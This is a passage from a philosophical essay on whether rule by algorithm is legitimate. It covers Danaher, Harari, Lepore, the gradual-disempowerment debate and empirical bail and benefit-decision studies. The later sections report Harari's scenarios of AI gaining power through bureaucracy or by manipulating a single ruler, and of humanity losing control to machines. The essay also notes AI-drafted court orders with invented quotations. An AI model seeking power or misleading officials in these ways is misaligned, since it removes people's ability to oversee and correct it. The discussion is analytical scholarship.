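Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, raises a different objection to the argument. He agrees that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only because opaque government leads to violations of obligations to the public and of the public's rights. A minister who conceals the reasons for closing a hospital, for example, wrongs people who are owed an explanation. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. If so, the standards that make an opaque minister illegitimate apply with somewhat less force to an opaque algorithm, and critics of algocracy need another ground for their objection.

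The first half of this seems right and improves on Danaher's argument. Few people mind not understanding how a thermostat works. Opacity becomes a political problem when someone is owed a reason, a hearing or a chance to object and doesn't get it.

The second half depends on who is making the decision. Software can't owe anyone an explanation. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the same starting premise, that "a computer can never be held accountable", and the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Volkov's premise about software is thus compatible with a conclusion quite unlike his, since nobody being able to hold a machine to the duties of office may be a reason not to give it one.

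In practice, officials still hold power over how governments use algorithms. One official bought the audit model, another set the score at which an audit begins, and a third signs the letters. Stone and Mittelstadt define legitimacy as a relation between the people subject to a decision and the people who wield power through the system, including those who design, deploy and use it. On this view, officials who buy a model keep the obligations they already had, and buying it can put them in breach of those obligations.

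The breach might be a violation of what Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) call "duties of consideration". In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, they argue that decision-makers owe these duties to the people they decide about, that the duties concern both what decision-makers know and what they do, and that using an automated system sometimes violates them. For example, a parole board might refuse a prisoner because of a score that none of its members can interpret. The duty to consider the prisoner's case belongs to the board, not the software, and on this account the board may have failed in it even if the score was accurate.

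Some courts have treated officials in much this way. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a planned development on land that First Nations women held sacred. The law required a minister to consider the representations people had made, but the minister relied on a summary. One judge said the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the issues. Another said that someone who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations. This reasoning would seem to cover a minister who signs whatever a program recommends, though no computer was involved in the case. Pasquale concedes that no minister can read everything (a later case ran to over 700 pages of submissions) and asks only that the minister carefully consider the core arguments.

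Courts have also held public bodies responsible for systems too complicated for the people affected to understand. According to *The contractual vacuum*, a public body that outsources a system remains formally responsible for it but no longer holds the facts a court would need to see. The District Court of The Hague ruled that a Dutch framework for detecting welfare fraud by algorithm violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or foreseeable enough. Pasquale notes that British and Australian courts can strike down a decision when an official has relied on technology instead of exercising discretion, whereas American law has no such doctrine and puts more weight on whether the agency gave a satisfactory explanation.

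These rulings don't refute Volkov, who asks about a political system in which an algorithm oversees the government. If no official chose the system, supervised it or could switch it off, nobody would owe the duties, and his objection would be strong. It also has some force today for minor, routine decisions such as speeding tickets, which nobody expects an official to consider individually. In cases between these extremes, opacity undermines legitimacy through the people who chose to rely on the opaque system.

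### Are officials any easier to understand?

Danaher's second premise is that relying on algorithms reduces participation and comprehension. Whether it does depends on how much of each people had before. *Institutional Opacity, Epistemic Vulnerability, and Institutional Testimonial Justice* describes how people who depend on an institution with hidden workings, and who keep failing to give "the right answers", begin to suspect that officials are applying standards nobody has told them about. They are often right, even when no computer is involved. Danaher admits that no one can understand all the reasons for the decisions that affect them, but he calls this a compromise that a society should escape if it can.

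Officials may not even know their own reasons. Chomanski draws on a 2010 review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer of research on how judges decide. In one study it covered, judges deciding on bail cited a complex set of considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but it was the prosecutor's recommendation that predicted their decisions. Chomanski concludes that people who contrast transparent judges with opaque machines are comparing an ideal judge with a real machine. He suspects that voters, most of whom don't know how their government decides anything, may have little to lose from opaque algorithms.

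The evidence about judges is a problem for Danaher's argument, but Chomanski's conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. A stated reason can describe what caused a decision, and it can also offer a justification that other people can check. The bail judges seem to have described the causes of their decisions badly, but they could still have offered justifications that others could check. If a judge writes that a defendant has no ties to the town, the defendant's lawyer can produce a wife, a lease and a job, and a higher court can reverse the decision, whatever actually caused it. The lawyer can't challenge an unexplained risk score this way because there is no stated reason to rebut.

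Opacity also creates problems for officials. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when people can't understand a system well enough to challenge it, their complaints stop working as "fire alarms", and the experts who use the system can't catch its errors. These errors can spread further than the bias of a judge in one courtroom, because an agency may apply the same faulty model to everyone. However, a single model also leaves a more consistent record for statisticians to study.

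It is unclear whether better explanations of the models would restore what people have lost. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining models since Danaher wrote in 2016, but as of 2024, Stone and Mittelstadt still considered it an open question whether these methods are useful to non-experts. A model may have millions of features that depend on one another, so an explanation of the whole model is likely to be incomplete or highly simplified, and a more exact explanation may cover only a single result.

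Someone with a grievance may care only about a single result. One technique finds a change that would have altered that result, without requiring the person to understand how the model works. For example, it could tell a refused borrower that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been twice as high. Chomanski objects that the borrower now has to trust the technique, which also takes expertise to assess, so the same problem arises again. That seems true but less damaging than he suggests, because the borrower can at least tell whether the stated income is wrong.

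Language models have changed the situation more, because they can write out a full set of reasons in ordinary prose. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google service in appeals about unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply its analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the decision. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

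The claimant gets reasons in plain English, and probably more of them than an overworked referee would have written. That seems to answer Danaher completely, but the reasons may be false. Pasquale cites orders that the staff of two American federal judges drafted with such tools. The orders misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. A referee with five minutes can hardly check an analysis against a long transcript. Courts that hear further appeals generally defer to the referee on the facts, so they might be unable to correct a mistake that the referee signed without noticing.

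The reasons software gives can also be accurate without being the real reasons for its recommendation. Suppose it writes that a claimant left her job without good cause, and the transcript supports this. The recommendation might still have depended on something the analysis never mentions, such as her halting English. Fluent prose isn't evidence either way, since a program that has learned the pattern of past rulings can produce a plausible paragraph for either result. Pasquale attributes this to the software merely predicting the next word, but that alone doesn't settle the matter. The test is whether the stated reasons made the difference, and the bail studies show that humans can fail it too.

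An auditor can at least test software by giving it the same file again with one detail changed. This is very hard to do with a judge, who would remember the case. If the software's stated reason is the real one, its recommendation should change when the transcript says that the employer dismissed the claimant, and stay the same when only her grammar improves. The test covers only the changes that somebody thinks to try, and the claimant can't run it herself, so its value depends on whether the agency lets outsiders run it.

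Pasquale has a further objection that no test would meet. He thinks a legal decision should reflect a responsible person's engagement with the case, including some grasp of what a refusal would do to the claimant, and that reasons no person has thought through are a substitute for justice. This is a claim about participation by officials, and a reader who cares only about accuracy will not share it. But even if every analysis under the Nevada plan were correct, claimants could lose the chance to persuade someone at the department to reconsider, if nobody there had thought about the case to begin with.

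### The argument in a narrower form

Danaher's first premise was too strong and his second too general. A corrected version of the argument is roughly that a public authority has a weaker claim to rule people when it coerces them on grounds that neither they nor anyone acting for them can practically examine. Some uses of algorithms make those grounds harder to examine than they were under the previous procedure. Officials who adopt such a system therefore owe the public a justification for it, which must be stronger the more a decision can hurt someone.

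This objection does not apply to speed cameras, because a driver who gets a ticket can look at the photograph. It counts only mildly against a model that picks tax returns for audit, provided that an auditor then reviews the return with an open mind and the taxpayer can dispute the bill. It counts heavily against an unexplained score that keeps someone in jail. It would also count against the Nevada plan if referees merely signed what the software wrote, even if it was well written. In each case, an agency could try to meet the objection by showing that the system gets much better results, or that the officials it replaced were no easier to question, which may well be true of some benefit offices.

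## Harari's argument that liberal institutions lose their basis

Danaher's argument assumes that citizens can demand a justification from their government and make trouble if it gives a bad one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari doubts that they will keep this ability. He writes about liberal institutions (elections, individual rights, courts, a free press and markets), which treat the individual's own choices as a source of authority. He thinks these institutions did well in the twentieth century partly because technology happened to favour them, and that technology may soon stop favouring them.

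Harari first made the case in his book *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, his 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, focuses on the political side. Harari tells stories more often than he states premises, and he mixes four arguments that are worth separating because some are much better than others. He also insists that he isn't forecasting. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Homo Deus* (2017), he showed a satellite picture of Korea at night, with the South full of light and the North almost black. Both countries had electricity but chose to use it differently.

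### Rights that rested on usefulness

One argument concerns why governments began to look after ordinary people at all:

1. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, states invested in ordinary people and gave them political power largely because they needed them as soldiers and workers.
2. Machines are ending that need.
3. A state that doesn't need its people has less reason to invest in them, and they have less to bargain with.
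4. So ordinary people may lose their political power along with their usefulness.

Harari supports the first premise with the example of dictatorships. He argues that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools, hospitals and sewers for millions of poor people because their leaders wanted strong armies and productive factories, not out of kindness.

Harari's evidence for the second premise starts with armies, which used to recruit millions of ordinary men and now rely on small numbers of professionals with drones and software. He expects the economy to follow. In *The rise of the useless class* (2017), an extract from *Homo Deus*, he reasons that humans are themselves algorithms produced by natural selection, and that a sum comes out the same on a wooden abacus as on a plastic one. He therefore sees no reason to think any human ability will stay beyond computers for ever. Machines can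 take people's jobs without matching most of those abilities, because jobs have become more specialised. A taxi driver's work is much narrower than that of a hunter-gatherer, who had to find mushrooms, track mammoths and bandage wounds. New jobs will appear, but Harari asks whether humans will do them better than machines.

The third premise depends on the difference between exploitation and irrelevance. A miner who stops work costs the mine's owner money, but someone whose work nobody wants has nothing to withhold. Harari applies this distinction to the 2016 votes for Brexit and Donald Trump, arguing that many of these voters still had political power but feared losing their economic worth. He contrasts them with the Russian and Cuban revolutionaries, who were vital to the economy but had no political power.

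Hitler and Stalin complicate the argument because they needed the masses as much as any democracy did, yet gave them schools without a free vote. Need may explain the schools, but something else has to explain the rights. Argument and organisation are part of the explanation. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, and since they had always been useful to the economy, their usefulness can't explain the date. Retired people are also a problem for the premise, because they neither fight nor work but keep their votes and pensions. Harari could reply that they live under institutions that exist because most people are still useful. That may be so, but it means those institutions can protect some people who aren't useful, though nobody knows how many.

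Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related complaint that more recent scenarios of this kind show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who bargained over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. But the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts, so their strike supports both Harari's premise and the objection to it. The objection works best as a point about timing, because people who still have leverage can use it to secure rights that will remain after the leverage is gone.

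Being unneeded might also help people govern themselves. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that citizens have always had too little time for self-government, and that AI could give them more by taking over productive labour. Athenian democracy worked, to the extent it did, because its citizens had time for it. The paper concedes that the surrounding institutions determine how people use freed time. Athens is a mixed example, though, because slaves did much of the work but poorer citizens rowed the warships on which the city's power depended. Harari could cite those rowers as evidence for his own argument.

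### Who knows what a person wants

A second argument is about the justification for liberal institutions:

1. Liberal institutions treat people's own feelings and choices as the highest authority.
2. The justification for this is that nobody knows those feelings and wishes better than the person who has them.
3. Algorithms with enough data about a person will know them better.
4. So the justification fails, and authority passes to the algorithms.

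Harari presents this as the latest of several shifts. In medieval Europe, people looked to God for authority. What he calls humanism moved authority to human feelings, so that voters decide who rules and the customer is always right. "Dataism", his name for the next view, moves it to data. His example is choosing a book. A priest would have recommended the Bible, and a humanist would have said to browse a shop and trust one's instincts. Amazon recommends a book based on what millions of people have read, and its Kindle records where each reader slows down or gives up. With sensors on the reader's body, Amazon could learn the emotional effect of every sentence in *War and Peace*, most of which the reader will forget. It could then advise on whom to marry or vote for. Its advice wouldn't have to be perfect, only better than the judgment of the average person, who often makes terrible decisions.

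*Homo Deus* supports this by arguing against free will. If a choice is only the result of biochemical processes, there is no free inner self that would necessarily be hidden from an outside observer.

The second premise is the weakest. Many defences of liberal rights don't rely on self-knowledge. People may deserve a vote because it lets them remove a government that harms them, or because nobody is entitled to rule an equal without a justification the equal could accept. Someone who is bad at predicting what will make them happy still has an interest in not being jailed for criticising a minister. Denying free will doesn't help Harari much either, because if biochemistry determines the voter's choices, it also determines the ruler's, and it gives neither a claim to govern the other.

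The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premises were true, because the ability to predict people's choices doesn't give anyone the authority to make those choices for them. Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", applies equally to Amazon. If a program could predict every vote correctly, a government that counted the predictions and cancelled the election might install the same winner, but it would be measuring citizens instead of letting them act. "Knowing someone better" is also ambiguous. A program that correctly predicts that a dieter will eat the cake may be no guide to whether he should. And a company that knows its customers very well still has its own reasons for recommending one thing over another.

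Harari might answer that he is describing what people will come to believe. If voters decide that their feelings are biochemistry that a machine can read better than they can, they may stop valuing elections, whatever philosophers say. That is possible, but it is a prediction about liberalism's popularity, and he offers little evidence that voters support liberalism because they think they know themselves best.

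In the 2018 essay, Harari makes a more worrying version of the argument, that someone who can read feelings may also be able to change them. He warns of democracy turning into "an emotional puppet show". In the Carnegie Council talk, he imagined Facebook deciding an American election by finding 100,000 undecided people in Pennsylvania and working out what to tell each of them, though he stressed that this was hypothetical. Such manipulation would undermine elections on almost any theory of what justifies them, since voters can't remove a bad government if it can reliably make them feel content. But the argument depends heavily on the manipulation being reliable, and politicians have always tried to manipulate voters and have often failed.

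### One centre or many

Harari's third argument treats a political system as a way of handling information. In *‘Homo sapiens is an obsolete algorithm’*, another extract from *Homo Deus*, he describes a Dataist view of the whole human species as one data-processing system, with individuals as its chips. The 2018 essay applies the idea to states:

1. Democracies spread the work of processing information and making decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate it.
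2. In the twentieth century, nobody could process a whole country's information in one place fast enough, so democracies usually made better decisions.
3. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning improves with more data.
4. So AI may give dictatorships the advantage that democracies used to have.

In *Homo Deus*, Harari thought that technology might develop too fast for parliaments and dictators alike. By 2018 he thought that dictators might benefit. He says that a government that ignores privacy and collects complete data on a billion people will get much better algorithms than one with partial data on a million. It could order everybody to have their DNA sequenced and get ahead in medicine.

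More data removes only some kinds of error. A random sample of a million people gives the share who carry a common gene to within about 0.1 percentage points. A billion people would narrow that to about 0.003, which would rarely affect a decision. The larger sample helps far more with rare patterns, such as uncommon diseases. Neither sample size corrects systematic errors. If local officials inflate their harvest figures to please the capital, the total will be too high however good the capital's computer is.

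Harari's own essay contains an example of an error by a centralised system. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software misread the Arabic as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him in case he planned to run people over. They released him when they realised the mistake. Surveillance did not prevent an error that any neighbour who read Arabic would have caught, and it was corrected only because someone was willing to check again. Harari also praises the prospect of updating a billion AI doctors in a split second, but a mistaken update would reach them just as fast.

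AI could still make dictatorships more secure without leading them to better decisions. Harari thinks that surveillance lets surprisingly few soldiers control the West Bank, partly because people who can't communicate privately find it very hard to organise. A regime with that power could survive a long run of bad decisions. This is a better argument than the one about efficiency, and it also weakens the hope that organised resistance will protect people's rights.

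### Authority that people give away

The last argument needs no dictator:

1. People let an algorithm decide when experience shows that it decides better than they do.
2. People who stop making a kind of decision lose the ability to make it.
3. They then can't check the algorithm or manage without it, even if they are formally free to overrule it.
4. Elections and markets depend on people who decide for themselves, so they become a facade as this spreads.

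Harari's usual example is Google Maps. A driver feels they should turn right, but the phone directs them left, and if they ignore it they get stuck in traffic. After a few years of following the phone, they no longer know the city. Harari says in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls* that the driver still has authority in theory, but in practice it has shifted to the algorithm. In the 2018 essay, Harari imagines Anna Karenina asking her phone whether to stay with her husband or elope with Count Vronsky.

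The step from trusting algorithms with maps to trusting them with marriage is doubtful, because the two give such different feedback. A driver soon finds out whether the route was quick, but Anna would never learn how the other life would have gone, and a voter never sees how the losing party would have governed. People therefore can't learn from experience that an algorithm decides such things better. They might trust it anyway because they came to trust algorithms with maps, but that would be a mistake, and someone could point it out to them.

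People also do not always lose power when they hand over a decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment and argues that deference is not inherently a problem. A patient who follows a doctor's advice, for example, can still get a second opinion. Harari's argument applies where people can no longer take the decision back, and his lost drivers are a fair example. It may apply to officials sooner than to voters, because a tax office that stops training inspectors will soon have nobody who can judge whether its audit model is any good.

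### From obedient tools to native bureaucrats

In 2018 Harari wrote that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", which would let the already powerful consolidate their power. He thought science fiction was wrong to focus on AI rebelling.

Harari has since reversed his confident 2018 claim about obedience. The reversal was less sudden than it may seem, because that claim was itself something of a departure from his earlier views. In *Homo Deus* he had already imagined algorithms that own companies and obey no human master. In 2017 he told a questioner that humans would probably stay in control in the short term, but that the algorithms might later become too sophisticated for even the elite to understand.

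*Nexus*, Harari's 2024 book on the history of information networks, made two changes, one of which was to treat AI as an agent. He explained this in an interview with Jiménez Barca (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari*, saying that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but a weapon with AI could choose which building to hit and might even invent another weapon.

The other change was an emphasis on institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes. Harari compares the Ten Commandments with the United States Constitution. Both originally accepted slavery, but only the Constitution included an amendment procedure. Elections, courts, a free press and scientific journals all give somebody the job of finding errors and some power to fix them. This repairs the argument about information, because it attributes the strength of democracies to correcting errors rather than to computing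 capacity, which a dictator with enough machines could match. In *Nexus*, Harari also argues that dictators have reason to worry about AI. An AI trying to take power in a democracy would have to get round many institutions, but in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one suspicious man. Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him.

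*Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)* (Neely, 2026) summarises a 2026 talk in Milan in which Harari argues that AI can gain power through paperwork. He is answering the common reassurance that an AI dropped in a jungle could never mine iron or build an army. A banker who can't use an axe can still clear a forest by writing documents and moving them through the financial system, and AI is a "native bureaucrat" that can handle more of the paperwork than any banker or lawyer. Neely calls Harari's further forecasts, such as AI judges and theologians, speculative, but thinks the basic point doesn't depend on them. Once an organisation connects a program's output to money and permissions, the program has institutional power, and someone should ask which decisions it can trigger without a human signature and who can contest them. Harari's argument is very close to Danaher's idea of algocracy.

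Harari has also changed his account of why people hand over authority. In *Homo Deus*, they did it willingly because the advice was good. According to K-News' *Харари* (2026), he said in a recent Prague talk that competition will force banks and governments to do it. A digital banker remembers every transaction and never sleeps, so a bank that keeps its human bankers loses business. This pressure is harder to resist than good advice from Google Maps, since an organisation may see the danger and still feel unable to stop. He also compared people to chickens on a farm that closes because bond yields rose and its owner went bankrupt. An AI may close a factory for reasons that no human could follow, just as no chicken could understand bond yields.

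The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that Harari returned to his chicken comparison in London in October 2026, saying he expected the gap in intelligence between AI and people to be at least as large as the one between people and chickens. He also claimed that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Voters do dismiss ministers who are cleverer than they are, and shareholders direct engineers, but they do it through institutions, and the differences in intelligence are small. If the gap with AI is as large as Harari expects, the remedy in *Nexus* may not work, because an institution can correct only the errors that somebody in it can recognise. His answer is to use existing AI for things like medicine and not to race towards superintelligence. He said that humans were still in control and could remain so.

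### The companies behind the machines

The historian Jill Lepore is much more interested in who owns machines than in whether they will outwit people. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai's 2026 review, *Rule by automation*). In a Scientific American interview, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore adds that nobody elected the owners of those corporations and that the governed never consented.

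Lepore doesn't object to machinery in government as such. She accepts that tools like the tabulating machines the United States was using for its census by the 1890s and the Social Security numbers it introduced in the 1930s help a state pay benefits and collect taxes. She dates the present era from around the start of this century, when a libertarian hostility to law in cyberspace spread from the early internet to social media and then to AI. That hostility left a few companies whose leaders, in her view, see themselves as above the nation-state. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* describes the result as a handful of billionaires steering a system that looks machine-driven.

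Lepore, like Harari, describes authority passing from religion to people and then to data, but she draws the opposite lesson. Harari takes seriously the idea that algorithms will know people better than they know themselves. Lepore calls the claim that machines know what humans cannot "mystification", and argues that it protects the owners of the machines much as divine right protected kings. In her view, anyone who asks whether authority is moving to the Amazon algorithm should also ask what Amazon gains from it.

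This fits the risk-scoring program COMPAS well, since a private company makes it. It fits less well where a public agency builds its own models, or in China, where the ruling party tightly controls the economy. It also hardly applies to a system that escapes its owners' control. As evidence that the artificial state may be falling, Lepore cites the American backlash against data centres, in which voters of both parties have removed officials who approved them. The backlash shows that people can still stop a data centre in their own town, but it doesn't show that they can control what the software does. Szalai finds Lepore's picture of the older democracy sentimental, and doubts that a badly paid worker rushing to vote before the polls close finds it very romantic. If most people took little part in government to begin with, machines have replaced less human participation than Lepore suggests.

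### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Lepore and Harari (2018) both describe an elite that gains from what everyone else loses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on what they call "gradual disempowerment", that the same forces could operate without anyone intending harm and could eventually leave the elite powerless too.

Their starting point is close to Harari's argument about usefulness. People influence the economy and the state explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human participation. A state depends on taxes from people's work, on soldiers and police who are willing to follow orders, and on the cooperation of clerks and the public. A government that badly mistreats its people risks losing all of these.

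AI could weaken this dependence gradually, even if each AI does exactly what its operator wants. As machines do more of the work, more of the state's revenue comes from the firms that own them and less from wages, so the government has more reason to please the firms. Automated security forces make it less dangerous for the government to ignore unrest. Officials turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens find it harder to follow what the state is doing. Elections continue but have less influence on what the government does. These effects reinforce one another, since companies can spend their new wealth on changing the law, and a culture increasingly produced by AI may persuade people that the changes are fine.

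David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He is unusually pessimistic, and puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. *Rules Before Oracles* expresses the hope that free time will produce better citizens, but Duvenaud expects it to alarm governments. He thinks a state would collapse if it tolerated 30 or 40% of the population having nothing to do but agitate for a larger share of its payments, so governments would restrict protest. They would also no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

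The shift could begin well before AI replaces people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI systems. If those teams outcompete people by being more efficient, but their work drifts from what people value, human influence can decline even while many people still have jobs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, denies that all humans would lose out. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the machines and receive the income, and a government could tax any wages that AI systems earned. The people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group, unless the AI systems have goals of their own. It adds that a slow problem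 leaves time to respond.

Duvenaud answers the point about ownership with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, and they could see what was happening. Yet most of the new wealth went to other people, without anyone having to confiscate the aristocrats' estates. Shares in today's companies might similarly turn out to be a small part of an economy dominated by new companies. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that humans would eventually lose even a small income, and claims only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

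This dispute matters less to the future of liberal institutions than it first appears to, because *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states would lose their incentive to care about most citizens. If a few dozen people kept control, ordinary people would still lose their say in government, even though humanity had not lost power to machines. The reply about time is more relevant here. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, and for assuming much the same outcome everywhere, although the European Union's labour protections, for example, might absorb the shock better than American institutions would. Both points are reasonable, but neither guarantees that people will act while their votes and work still matter, and a slow decline may give them few obvious occasions to do so.

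### Rightful rule and lasting self-rule

Harari's worry that people will stop governing themselves is separate from Danaher's question of whether rule by algorithm is legitimate. Danaher would object if a democracy used an unexplained score to detain defendants, even if its elections were secure. Harari's worry could come true even in a state that publishes its code and explains every decision, if its citizens no longer had any way to make it change course.

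The two problems can also make each other worse. A citizen with a valid complaint about an opaque system needs power to make officials listen, and Harari fears people will lose that power. People who keep it but can't understand the systems may use it badly, for instance by voting out a government over an error that the next government's software will repeat.

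## Good results as a reason to hand decisions over

Danaher and Harari both worry about what people lose when software helps to govern them, but people also lose a great deal when officials govern them badly. When an official wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may be unable to pay the rent, even if the official listened politely. If an algorithm would have decided the case correctly, keeping the official harmed that claimant. On Danaher's mixed view, good results also count towards legitimacy, so he has to take this argument seriously.

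The legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, argues that automation could fulfil the aims of administrative law, which exists largely to control how officials use the power legislatures delegate to them. A national program may depend on thousands of officials, any of whom might cut corners or serve their own interests, whereas software applies its designers' objective in every case. Automation can also save money. Estonia has automated much of its bureaucracy and saves an estimated 2% of its GDP each year. And it can be more accurate. The US Veterans Administration adopted a model to identify veterans at high risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists.

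Coglianese thinks an agency can justify using an algorithmic system without explaining each result. A regulator who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could show that a model meets its objective at least as well as the process it replaced. This argument depends heavily on the evidence that the model is accurate.

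### Formulas, experts and the bail study

Psychologists tested the claim long before machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl, whom Danaher cites, reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies. The formula was clearly better in a third to a half of them, depending on the analysis, and the expert was clearly better in 6 to 16%.

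The best-known test in government is a study of bail that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. American judges decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases to predict which defendants would commit misconduct if released, mostly by failing to appear in court, and then simulated what would have happened if the courts had followed it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the model could have cut this misconduct by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more misconduct.

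The judges paid too much attention to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, perhaps because it copied their habits without their inconsistency. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has since written that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

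The study's central difficulty is that when the model would have released someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check. Jailed defendants may not have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the data, such as a gang tattoo.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict judge releases 700. The outcomes for all 900 are on record, so the researchers can have the model pick the 200 riskiest of them to jail, then compare the remaining 700 with the 700 the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 700 miss court, the model has chosen the extra 200 people to jail better than the strict judge did,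 and the researchers haven't had to guess how any of them would have behaved. The records can't show what the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge would have done, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about them.

Many other systems have the same gap in evidence. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) points out that software that screens job applicants gets no feedback about the people it rejects. A tax agency likewise learns little about the returns it never audits.

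Judges may also have had aims other than low risk. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that he can keep his job hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Bail suits the comparison fairly well because the law told these judges to consider only risk, and the gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges preferring to release people with jobs or spouses. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he estimated at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but letting it decide every case was an improvement only on some views of what bail is for.

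### Recent comparisons

The bail study was a simulation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk score in about half of the cases, and seeing it made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. Replacing the judge with the score would have been worse than having the judge decide unaided, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble, without clearly catching more of those who would have. Llama 3, now a very old language model, did worse than the judge in much the same way.

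These results don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who used a very different algorithm, a machine-learning model that combined many decision trees. The Dane County score adds up points for nine factors, such as age and past convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most of the risk tools courts use are of this older kind. In one review they cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Such a tool ranks someone who goes on to offend above someone who doesn't about two times in three. A government therefore can't rely on the bail study as evidence that its own points score works.

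Newer models do much better on questions of law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had already given to 61 US federal judges. A woman had been badly injured while a friend was driving, and a court had put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law didn't, so the question was which state's law applied. The researchers used eight versions of the case, varying where the accident happened, which court was hearing the case and which party was more sympathetic. The judges followed the law 52% of the time, while GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an earlier experiment by the same pair with a war crimes appeal, in which an older model also followed precedent while judges were swayed by sympathy for the defendant.

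However, the judges' mistakes in the damages case were skewed against applying the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, when the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a disfigured woman who would otherwise have lost two-thirds of her award. One of the two legal tests was also loose enough that some of these "errors" may have been a proper use of discretion. If judges should bend a harsh rule, GPT-5's perfect score is partly a defect.

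The experiment also supplied all the facts, which benefit offices rarely have. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write unemployment claims, some of which lacked a fact that the law required. The right answer to those claims was that nobody could decide yet. Four leading AI systems, given the statutes and official guidance, gave that answer only 15% of the time on average. When told more firmly to hold back, they hesitated over clear cases too. Making the software list the missing facts before deciding raised accuracy across all the cases to 89%. The study didn't test human officials on the same claims, so it can't show who is better, but it does show that accuracy depends heavily on how an agency sets a system up. In 2015, for example, Michigan's automated system falsely accused over 20,000 people of unemployment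 fraud.

Some of the best evidence that algorithms can improve decisions comes from a trial in which people kept the final say. In a randomised trial with 4,681 observations, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave child protection workers an algorithm's predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%.

### Whether automation protects minorities

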